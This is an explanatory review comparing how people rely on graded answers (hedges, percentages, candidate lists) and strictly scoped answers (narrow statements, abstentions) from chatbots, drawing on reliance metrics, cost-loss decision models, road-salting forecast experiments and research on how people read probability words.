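# How users handle graded and strictly scoped answers from conversational AI

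## The two kinds of answer and how reliance on them is measured

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give wrong answers, which often read as smoothly as right ones. A system can handle uncertainty in two ways. It can give a graded answer, which covers the whole question and indicates how likely or well supported the answer is, or a strictly scoped answer, which states without qualification only what the system can support and leaves out the rest.

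Few experiments directly compare graded answers with strictly scoped ones. Most compare one of the two with an unqualified answer, which covers the whole question with no sign of doubt and no stated limit. It is therefore important to know what each experiment compared and what it counted as reliance.

### One question, six answers

Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The replies below are invented examples, not medical advice.

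| Form of the answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | Yes, you can take them together. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think you can take them together. |
| With a percentage | Yes, you can take them together. I put the chance that this is right for you at 90%. |
| List of candidates | Most likely you can take both at once. Less likely, you should leave a few hours between them. Least likely, you should avoid one of them. |
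| Narrow flat statement | Ibuprofen and paracetamol are different drugs, so taking both does not double your dose of either. |
| Abstention | I can't answer that question. |

An answer can be graded with a hedge, a percentage or a ranked list. A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the hedge "I'm not sure, but" on people answering medical questions. When a question asks for a number, a range can also signal doubt.

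The narrow flat statement is strictly scoped. It is true, but it leaves open whether this particular person, with their other medicines and their stomach, can take both. Abstention is the extreme case, in which the system declines to answer a particular question at all. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, where participants sometimes got no advice on a financial choice, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) list high uncertainty, missing evidence and possible harm as reasons to abstain. A user who sees only "I can't answer that" does not know which of these applies.

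An unqualified answer is easy to confuse with a scoped one because both are flat in tone. "Yes, you can take them together" might come from a system that answers everything, or from one that answers only when its support is strong and otherwise declines. A user can know which policy the system follows only if someone explains it or if the system has declined often enough for the pattern to show. Wolczynski and colleagues reflect this in their terms by separating the rule that decides when a system advises from the "regime" that users meet, which includes both the explanation of the rule and the experience of living with it.

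Some answers fall between the two kinds. A chatbot asked how long a dose of ibuprofen lasts could reply, with complete certainty, "between two and twelve hours". This looks like a graded answer, but the chatbot can be certain only because the answer is imprecise. Psychologists call an answer's level of precision its grain size, so "the 1990s" has a coarser grain than "March 1994". A wide range given without doubt works much like a scoped answer, since it states what the system can support and leaves out the exact figure. It would become a graded answer if the chatbot added "I'm 80% sure".

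Lists raise the same difficulty. A prediction set is a list of candidate answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 times in 100. It provides a strong claim that the right answer is on the list, but no claim about any single item.

A question is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablet?" is ambiguous because there are many blood pressure tablets. The system can resolve this by asking which tablet the user takes, but not by adding a percentage to its answer. Uncertainty is the doubt about the correct answer that remains once the question has one meaning. A graded answer can blur the two, because a user who reads "70% likely" may not be able to tell whether the figure reflects doubt about the facts or about what the user meant.

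### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a user does with an answer, whether they accept, adjust, check or ignore it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats overreliance strictly as behaviour. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, someone in a hurry may follow a chatbot they distrust, and someone who trusts it may still check its answer with a pharmacist.

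Questionnaires are a weak substitute for watching behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives a starker case. Participants judged chatbot advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet final donations did not differ between people who had chatbot advice, human advice or no advice. The averages could have matched even if everyone who received advice had followed it. When advisers suggested a sum, chatbots and humans suggested nearly the same one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), and people may already have meant to give about that much. Neither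 study compared graded or scoped answers.

### What experiments record

The standard set-up, called the judge-advisor system, comes from research on human advice. A person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again, so any change between the two answers is plausibly due to the advice. Experimenters often pay for accuracy at both stages so that people take the first answer seriously. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with university students, the first forecast counted for 25% of each round's score and the final one for 75%.

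In a common variant, people see the question and the advice together and answer only once. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and found that 20 took a first answer before showing the advice and four used the single-answer design, with some studies running both. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the single answer, partly because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI comes in, and partly because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Kim and colleagues used it because they did not expect participants to be able to answer the study's questions unaided. With a single answer, experimenters can't see whether one person changed their mind, so they can only compare groups.

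The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the system's. It overstates reliance because it includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. If researchers record people's answers before showing them the system's, they can set those cases aside and count how often people who initially disagreed switch. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance itself this way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation given that their own was different.

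Agreement is measured without regard to whether the system was right, but three other measures take correctness into account. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and final accuracy is the share of a person's final answers that are correct. Researchers differ in how they count the first two. For example, if a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it, Raees and Papangelis found that researchers in an older tradition count this as overreliance, while those in a newer one leave it out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the newer approach, on the ground that reliance can't be inferred when the person's first answer matches the advice. Overreliance rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same rule.

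For numerical questions there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a dose lasts 4 hours, the chatbot's answer is 8, and the person settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

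The weight of advice is typically well below 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice even when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, compared with 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The measure works less well for graded and scoped answers than for point estimates, because a range has no single number to put into the formula unless the experimenter picks one, such as the midpoint, and an abstention has none.

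### Why less agreement is not better reliance

In many experiments on doubt, agreement with the AI went down. Whether that is good depends on which answers people stopped accepting. Schoeffer and colleagues describe ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven, so a person who follows every answer gets seven right. The people in the other rows of the table each follow seven of the ten answers.

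| What the person does | Right answers followed (of 7) | Wrong answers followed (of 3) | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 7 | 3 | 100% | 70% |
| Rejects the 3 wrong answers | 7 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Rejects 2 wrong, 1 right | 6 | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Rejects 1 wrong, 2 right | 5 | 2 | 70% | 60% |
| Rejects 3 right answers | 4 | 3 | 70% | 40% |

Agreement falls by the same amount in every case, but final accuracy ranges from 40% to 100%. Someone who rejected three answers at random would average 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% from following every answer. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of doubt because they assume yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. A person who rejects a wrong dose still has to find the right dose.

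The rows differ in discrimination, which is how well a user or a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The person who rejects two wrong answers and one right one has followed 86% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones. The person who rejects one wrong answer and two right ones has followed 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, which is hardly any discrimination.

Calibration is a different property, which applies to stated confidence. It is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches the share of them that are right. If the system gives ten answers, seven of them right, and labels each one "70% sure", its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because the label doesn't show which three are wrong. If it instead labels the seven right answers "90%" and the three wrong ones "60%", its discrimination is perfect but its calibration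 is poor, because every answer at 90% was right and no answer at 60% was. A user who learned to reject the 60% answers would get all ten questions right, while a user who took 60% to mean "probably right" would accept all three errors.

Guo and colleagues use this distinction to divide participants' losses into two parts. They calculate the best score a rational person could reach with the information available, and then the best score such a person could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The difference is the loss from following too much or too little. Any further shortfall in the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discrimination. If we treat the ten decisions in the table as ten initial disagreements, with perfect knowledge as the benchmark, the person who follows everything loses three answers purely by following too often. The person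 who rejects one wrong answer and two right ones follows the AI exactly as often as they should, and loses four answers purely through poor discrimination. Telling people how accurate the system is overall might help with following too often, but to discriminate better they need some sign that differs between right and wrong answers.

Experimental results support examining reliance on right and wrong answers separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons with the same advice unexplained. But the explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice overall, and this effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling the two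 apart.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar split when users saw a list of two candidate answers. On a set of questions where the model had low confidence, the list raised accuracy over the study's baseline by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. This trade-off does not always occur. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several formats on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and found that explanations by a language model produced both the highest agreement and the best recovery from the AI's errors.

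Scoped answers can reduce measured overreliance without making users any less credulous. If the system in the table withholds three answers, two wrong and one right, and the user accepts the rest, the user accepts one wrong answer instead of three, and overreliance falls by two thirds. Whether the user ends up better off depends on what they do with the three unanswered questions, so a fair comparison with graded answers has to count final accuracy over all ten questions.

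All of these measures are harder to apply to open conversation. A single chatbot reply may argue for both options, decline to recommend either, or recommend one with varying confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what reliance means when a user accepts the argument but rejects the recommendation. They suggest recording more than the final choice, such as follow-up questions and clicks on sources.

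Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, took a similar approach with records of real conversations. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, and found that 28.7% asked for support or confirmation or disputed the answer. The rest count as accepting, which includes users who simply carried on, even if they checked the answer in another window. The records also don't include whether the chatbot was right, so they can be used to measure how often people question answers, but not to distinguish overreliance from good judgement.

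## What each kind of answer is worth to a decision

Most reliance studies count right and wrong answers, which leaves out how much harm each error does. A doctor who thinks a skin patch is more likely to be psoriasis than melanoma may still be right to test for melanoma, because missing a melanoma is much worse than running an unneeded test. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that accuracy in hindsight is a poor measure of a decision. They add that a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance. A fairer measure is how much a person would lose on average if they faced the same odds many times.

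### The cost-loss rule

Weather researchers study this with a simple model. A precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain, and someone who doesn't loses p × L on average. The precaution therefore pays when

p > C / L

If the precaution costs 20 and the loss is 100, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of loss is above 20%. This rule assumes that the precaution always works and that the person wants the lowest average cost. The rule also applies to chatbots if we treat checking an answer as the precaution. Suppose someone considers a harmful mistake 100 times as bad as the time and trouble of phoning a pharmacist. They should phone whenever the chance of such a mistake is above 1%, provided the pharmacist would catch it.

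Suppose a person faces ten decisions, each with a possible loss of 100 and a precaution that costs 20. The chance of loss is 10% in five of them and 40% in the other five. A system that states only the most likely outcome forecasts "no loss" all ten times. If the person believes these forecasts, they take no precautions, and their expected cost is 5 × 10 + 5 × 40 = 250. If the system states the probabilities instead, the person takes the precaution in the five 40% cases and accepts the risk in the others, at an expected cost of 5 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 150.

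A strictly scoped system might answer "safe" in the five 10% cases and stay silent on the rest. If the person takes the precaution whenever the system is silent, the expected cost is again 150. The scoped answers are worth exactly as much to this person as the probabilities, and they require no arithmetic.

The result is different for people whose precaution costs more or less. If it costs 50, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 50%, so a person who sees the probabilities takes no precautions and expects to lose 250. A person who takes the precaution whenever the system is silent expects to lose 5 × 10 + 5 × 50 = 300, more than if they had never consulted the system. If the precaution costs only 5, a person should take it all ten times, for a total of 50. Skipping it the five times the system answers "safe" raises their expected cost to 75.

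| Cost of the precaution | Pays when the chance of loss is above | Expected cost with flat "no loss" | With probabilities | With "safe" or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 250 | 50 | 75 |
| 20 | 20% | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 | 50% | 250 | 250 | 300 |

### A scoped answer fixes a threshold

The designer of the scoped system has to decide how small a risk counts as "safe". In the example, any cut-off between 10% and 40% produces the same answers. Those answers suit people whose own threshold, C/L, lies in that range, but leave everyone else worse off. If the system gives probabilities instead, users can apply their own thresholds. Hullman and colleagues value calibrated predictions because people who weigh errors differently from the system can still make the trade-off that suits them.

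Some of the scoped system's disadvantage comes from users not knowing what a silence means. If the person whose precaution costs 50 knew that every silence stood for a 40% risk, they would take no precautions and their expected loss would return to 250. Explaining the silences can't always close the gap, though. Suppose the five silences covered one case at 80% and four at 30%, which still average 40%. With probabilities, this person would take one precaution and expect to lose 220. With silences, they can't tell the 80% case from the others, so the best they can do is 250.

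Official warnings raise the same problem, because someone who sees only the warning colour can't tell whose losses were used to choose it. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* works out the best colour for each step of an eight-step forecast scale, first with the losses of a typical member of the public and then with those of the forecaster, who loses more from false alarms. At the sixth step, the best warning is red with the public's losses but amber with the forecaster's, which don't justify a red warning at any step.

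### The road-salting experiments

All of this assumes a user who knows their costs and applies the rule. *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) introduced the game that provides the best evidence on how far real people fall short. The player manages a town's roads in winter. Each simulated night they see a forecast and decide whether to pay for salt or risk a much larger penalty if the roads freeze.

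Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used the game in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, and LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes a series of such experiments in full. In the first experiment, 284 psychology students (after exclusions) each made 120 decisions. Salt cost $1,000 of play money and the penalty was $6,000, so salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

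Everyone saw the expected low temperature, such as 35°F. The control group saw only this flat forecast. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth saw advice to salt or not to salt from a decision aid, which applied the 17% rule without stating any probability. The advice is similar to a scoped answer because it sorts nights at a threshold that someone else chose and doesn't show how close each night was to it, but it isn't a scoped answer because it covers every night.

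LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather didn't affect the score. The table shows the results for the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The last two columns cover only nights near the threshold.

| What people saw with the temperature | Average cost above the best policy, per night | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when the chance was 17–23% |
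|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Showing people a percentage or a frequency removed a third or slightly more of the excess cost. The advice group did not differ reliably from the control group. People who saw a percentage or frequency also trusted the forecasts more than the control group did, although no group's average trust reached the midpoint of the five-point scale.

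These results need two large qualifications. First, the format made no reliable difference among the other 134 students, who began with the less accurate forecasts. Starting with bad forecasts seems to have made the later, better ones less useful to them too. Second, students in every group did poorly. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night. With the more accurate forecasts, the best policy cost $924, but students given percentages averaged about $1,015 and those given only the temperature about $1,064. Even the students whom the percentages helped would have done slightly better to ignore the forecast and always salt. The payment scheme may have encouraged them to gamble, because a student who salted every night earned no cash, but it can't explain the differences between groups, since it was the same for all of them.

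The students who saw percentages or frequencies were better at telling risky nights from safe ones. They salted on 77% of nights above the threshold and 16% of nights below it, compared with 70% and 26% for the other two groups. Their main mistake was setting their own threshold too high. Among those who reported using a percentage cut-off, the average was about 31%, nearly twice the 17% that the costs justified. Only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage or frequency described weighing the price of salt against the penalty. In terms of Guo and colleagues' division of losses, their discrimination was better but they took precautions too rarely.

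This weakness matters most when a small chance of serious harm justifies action. Just above the 17% threshold, students who saw a percentage more often failed to salt than those who saw only a temperature. Similarly, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes two studies in which maps of tornado probability led to more protective action than a conventional warning area where the risk was above 50% or 60%. At lower risks, the maps made little difference. A chatbot's "10% chance of a dangerous interaction" might have the same problem, since 10% sounds low to someone who hasn't thought about what the interaction could do.

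### Good advice and false alarms

A student who followed the decision aid every night would have matched the best policy, so its failure surprised LeClerc. In a second experiment, he tried explaining the aid. Some students read how it derived the 17% threshold, and others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run even if it looked wrong on some nights. Neither explanation lowered average costs or raised trust. The advice did help slightly near the threshold, where students who received it without an explanation chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 41% in the control group.

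The likely reason is that correct advice often looked wrong. Over 60 nights of the more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and the roads froze on only 17 of those nights, so nearly 60% of its warnings were false alarms. A good policy produces many false alarms when the precaution is cheap compared with the loss, but the students probably saw the salting as wasted money. On average they followed the aid for three nights before abandoning it.

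LeClerc tested warning less often as a remedy, with 354 students (after exclusions) playing a version of the game with a 20% threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the research on false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Depending on the group, the aid recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, and half the groups also saw the probability. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% had no reliable effect on costs, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the 20% advice cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night (the best possible was $920) and made people more likely to follow the advice.

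The experiment was a weak test of warning less often, because 53% of warnings were still false at the 40% cut-off, compared with 68% at the 10% cut-off. It provides better evidence that including a probability makes advice more credible. Someone told "salt tonight, there is a 25% chance of freezing" has a reason not to feel misled if the roads stay clear.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities and advice more directly. Its 240 participants played 100 rounds of a plain cost-loss game, in which a precaution costing either 25 or 75 tokens protected against a possible loss of 100. Everyone knew that the chance of loss averaged 50%. Each round, people saw that round's probability, a flat recommendation, both, or neither. Participants who received recommendations read in the instructions that following them would earn the most money on average.

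Which format worked better depended on whether the forecast agreed with what people would have done anyway. When a precaution costs 75 and the average risk is 50%, the sensible default is to take the risk. The table shows how often people in this version made the best choice.

| What people saw | When the best choice was the default | When it was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 22% |
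| Recommendation | 86% | 62% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Results were similar in the version with the cheaper precaution. Recommendations were slightly better than probabilities at keeping people on the default course, but much worse at moving them off it. In every format, past false alarms made people less willing to leave the default, especially when they had seen only recommendations. As in LeClerc's work, explaining how the recommendations were made did little to improve decisions.

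Recommendations changed behaviour in Bolton and Katok's experiment, whereas LeClerc's students mostly ignored them. One possible reason is that LeClerc's students also had a temperature forecast to use instead. Bolton and Katok gave everyone in a group the same costs, so the recommendation always suited the person who received it. They acknowledge that when costs differ, advice that is right for one user may be wrong for another. Their experiment therefore tested recommendations under favourable conditions, and probabilities still worked much better when the right choice went against people's habits.

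A scoped system could lose credibility in the same way, although neither set of experiments included a system that stayed silent. In the worked example, a person who takes a precaution at every silence will find the precaution unnecessary 60% of the time, about the same rate as the aid's false alarms.

### Wider evidence from weather forecasts

Most of these participants were students, but larger studies point in the same direction. In *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed 327 studies. Their main conclusion was that people generally make better decisions with probabilities than with flat forecasts, if the presentation is clear. Mylne (2023) draws heavily on their work and agrees with that conclusion in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Joslyn and Savelli add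 that the benefits hold for both graduates and people with a high school education or less.

In the Weather Game, one of the larger studies in Mylne's review, more than 8,000 people played an online game about running an ice cream business. Players who saw the chance of rain scored better on average than those who saw only a weather symbol. The extra information didn't confuse players when the flat forecast was enough to make the decision. In a smaller experiment by Roulston and Todd Kaplan, people who saw only a temperature forecast picked the most likely outcome 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw how uncertain it was. Most of the gain came from questions the experimenters had designed so that the uncertainty mattered.

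Another study in the review is more directly relevant to scoped answers. Participants saw either a warning colour alone or the colour with the likelihood and expected impact behind it. Those who saw the fuller warning made better decisions, although they still gave more weight to the colour than to the details. Behaviour also varied in line with participants' different payoffs, so people can fit risk information to their own stakes to some extent, even if few work out the right threshold.

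The flat forecasts in these studies were also less misleading than the worked example implies. People know that forecasts can be wrong, and LeClerc's control group often salted when the forecast was a degree or two above freezing. Allowing for such errors can save money. In the worked example, a person whose precaution costs 20 and who knows that a quarter of "no loss" forecasts are wrong would take the precaution every time and lose 200 instead of 250. But people can also overestimate the uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli found that people who saw a single temperature expected a wider spread of outcomes than those who saw a realistic range.

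### Probabilities read as flat forecasts

A graded answer helps only if people notice that it is graded. Joslyn and Savelli showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the temperature. Although a key explained the bracket, 36% of participants missed the uncertainty and read the top as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low. Dashed lines, blurred ends and a more prominent key didn't help. When Joslyn and Savelli gave the same information in words and numbers, 94% read it correctly.

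That result is encouraging for chatbots, which answer mostly in text, but text doesn't always prevent the error. When a German survey asked about a 30% chance of rain, most respondents thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. They understood the number but not what it referred to. Readers could make a similar mistake when a chatbot ends a five-part answer with "80% confident", because they can't tell whether the figure is the chance that the whole answer is right, the chance that each part is right, or the share of the answer that is right.

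Many studies would miss this problem because they tell participants in advance that the display shows uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli recommend first asking people what they think the display means.

### What does not carry over to chatbots

The experiments gave people reliable probabilities. LeClerc generated the outcomes from the stated probabilities, so the roads froze on about 11% of the nights with a stated chance of 10–16%. Real forecasts vary more in reliability. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* sorts the seasonal forecasts of a major European centre into five classes of reliability and finds examples of all five. Chatbots offer no general guarantee of reliability either, and Hullman and colleagues point out that the confidence scores inside neural networks often don't match how often the network is right.

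A graded answer can be worth less than a scoped one if its probabilities are wrong. In the worked example, suppose the system states 25% when the true risk is 10%, and 90% when it is 40%. A person whose precaution costs 20 would take it every time and pay 200. If the designers of a scoped system had set its cut-off by testing it against real outcomes, the system could still separate the two groups using the same numbers, and the person would pay 150. A scoped system only has to put cases on the right side of one cut-off, while probabilities have to be roughly right wherever a user's threshold might lie.

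Feedback is also much rarer outside the laboratory. The road managers learned the actual temperature after every decision, so they could learn from experience what a 20% chance meant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a contract may never learn whether the answer was right. This makes it harder for users to judge how reliable the chatbot's percentages are, but they may also lose trust more slowly after false alarms, since they won't notice most of them. Most of the road managers also failed to apply the rule even though they knew the price of salt and the size of the penalty, and chatbot users seldom know the equivalent figures for their own decisions.

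Finally, weather forecasts concern future events, while many questions to chatbots have answers that someone already knows. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found much less research on how people act on uncertainty about facts than on uncertainty about the future. One study it describes suggests that people may respond by waiting. Students who imagined not yet knowing whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than those who imagined knowing their result, and they were willing to pay a small sum to put off the decision. The road managers in the salting experiments couldn't wait or look anything up. Someone asking about ibuprofen can phone a pharmacist, and we can't tell from those experiments whether a percentage or silence would make that call more likely.

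## How people read words and percentages of likelihood

The road managers in the salting experiments saw exact percentages, but chatbots usually express doubt in words, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A user who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" or an interaction "possible" has to work out how much risk that means. Most research on how people do this compares words with numbers, both forms of graded answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues also included an unqualified answer in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), but none of the studies below included a strictly scoped one.

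### One word, many numbers

People differ most over what "possible" means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) of how people and language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Petridis and colleagues describe an older synthesis of 20 studies in which the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. Some people seem to take "possible" to mean "we can't rule it out" and others "it could go either way", so the average describes few of them well.

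Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review research in medicine, law, climate science and intelligence analysis, and find that people differ even on what "certain" and "impossible" mean. They differ more on words that suggest an event won't happen, such as "unlikely", than on words that suggest it will. One person can also take a word to cover a wide range of probabilities. For some physicians, "possible" covered 63 percentage points. Readers also tend to err towards the middle of the scale, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones.

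Some organisations try to solve this by publishing a table that defines each word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested NATO's table for intelligence reports, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The 1,202 participants saw the table and then read a fictional forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die). The forecast gave the likelihood as a word, a numerical range or both, and participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Some of those who got only words saw a version of the table without numbers, so the results below cover only the 902 people who saw the full table.

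| What the forecast contained | Best estimate within NATO's range | Best estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range | 69% | 6% |

A slider moved at random would land within a 30-point range about 30% of the time, so 40% is a poor result. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many people chose 50% to mean "don't know". In the group that saw only words, 11% gave about 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates, which suggests that some people don't connect such words with numbers at all. These people were no less numerate than the rest. When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges, but words still produced less agreement than numbers.

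The forecast's mention of "half" of the civilians may have drawn some people towards 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) used a share price forecast that didn't mention "half", and its participants still took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average and "likely" 63%. Carelessness probably also played a part. About a fifth of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate that wasn't between their own lowest and highest estimates, and nearly a third of those who saw a range gave an estimate outside it. But best estimates that contradicted the participant's own lowest and highest were about equally common in every group, so they don't explain why words did worse.

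These differences are large enough to change decisions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 20%, and a chatbot calls a 10% risk "unlikely". A reader who interprets the word as 10% will accept the risk, while one who interprets it as 40% will take the precaution, even if both understand the cost-loss rule.

### How the event changes the word

People read the same word, such as "likely", as a higher probability when the event is common. Ulmer and colleagues trace this finding to 1986 work by Thomas Wallsten and others. This can be sensible, since a reader who isn't sure what the word means can fall back on how often such events happen. But if a chatbot has already taken that frequency into account when choosing the word, a reader who adjusts for it counts it twice.

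The severity of an outcome also affects how people read these words. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. This seems to be because speakers tend to soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it.

Speakers soften bad news. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people had to tell a friend that the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable". Listeners don't always correct enough for this softening, so in exchanges between two people it can leave the listener thinking that severe events are less probable than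 milder ones.

Ulmer and colleagues warn that users may interpret a language model's words as if it had a human speaker's motives. A user who assumes that a chatbot is breaking bad news gently may read "a possible interaction" as a serious warning, even if the chatbot would also describe a mild rash as "possible". Adding a number reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dhami and Mandel found that context still affects how people read a word when a precise number accompanies it.

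### Phrases that imply advice

If a treatment works for 40% of patients, a chatbot could say that there is "some chance" it will work or that it is "not certain" to work. Both are true, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Psychologists call this difference the direction of a phrase. "A small probability" and "a slight hope" are positive, while "unlikely" and "doubtful" are negative.

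Whether a phrase is positive or negative affects decisions separately from the probability people take it to mean. Dhami and Mandel describe a study in which people were more willing to recommend a treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though they took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability. In another study, people took more precautions against a climate-related event when the warning used positive phrases, and more of those precautions proved unnecessary.

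Collins and Mandel tested how this implied advice affects trust in the person giving it. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a share. In the low-probability groups, the adviser said either that the share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). In the high-probability groups, the adviser said "likely" or gave a 70% or 75% chance. Participants then read that they had followed the forecast, by buying or not buying, and learned how the share performed.

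At high probabilities, people found an adviser who used words as credible as one who used numbers. At low probabilities, they thought better of the adviser who had given a number if the share rose, and of the one who had said "unlikely" if it fell. This fits the idea that people take "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and credit or blame the adviser for it. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous, because someone might consider it good odds for a large gain.

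The second experiment supported this explanation. Participants who read a low-probability forecast in words thought it conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while those who read it as a number thought it conveyed the probability more clearly. Credibility depended mostly on whether a clear implied recommendation had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for that, it made no difference how close the forecast's probability had been to the outcome.

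A directional phrase therefore has some of the drawbacks of the salting advice. "Serious side effects are unlikely" encourages readers to disregard the risk, even if they could easily guard against it. The designer of a scoped system at least has to choose a number for the cut-off, whereas a chatbot's wording can imply a recommendation without anyone having decided what risk is acceptable.

### The case for numbers

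Dhami and Mandel conclude that precise numbers are better than words when a decision matters. Numbers allow finer distinctions, while a typical person uses no more than ten probability words. Words are especially poor for rare events, because readers take phrases meant for risks below 10% to mean much higher risks.

People also combine numerical forecasts more accurately than verbal ones. They tend to average two numbers but add up two verbal forecasts, so "likely" from two sources can become "very likely". Numbers also make forecasters accountable, since anyone with a record of the outcomes can check their calibration.

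People usually prefer to receive likelihoods as numbers, but those who give them often prefer words, partly because they believe less numerate readers won't understand numbers. Dhami and Mandel argue that low numeracy is a weak reason to use words, because less numerate people also have more trouble telling probability words apart. Ulmer and colleagues are more cautious and cite studies in which people with low numeracy may misread numbers. They add that a figure such as 65% is often a rounded guess, so a number from a machine can seem more precise than it is.

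David Mandel is an author of this review and of both sets of experiments described above, so the evidence is less independent than it might seem, although the review covers the work of many other researchers.

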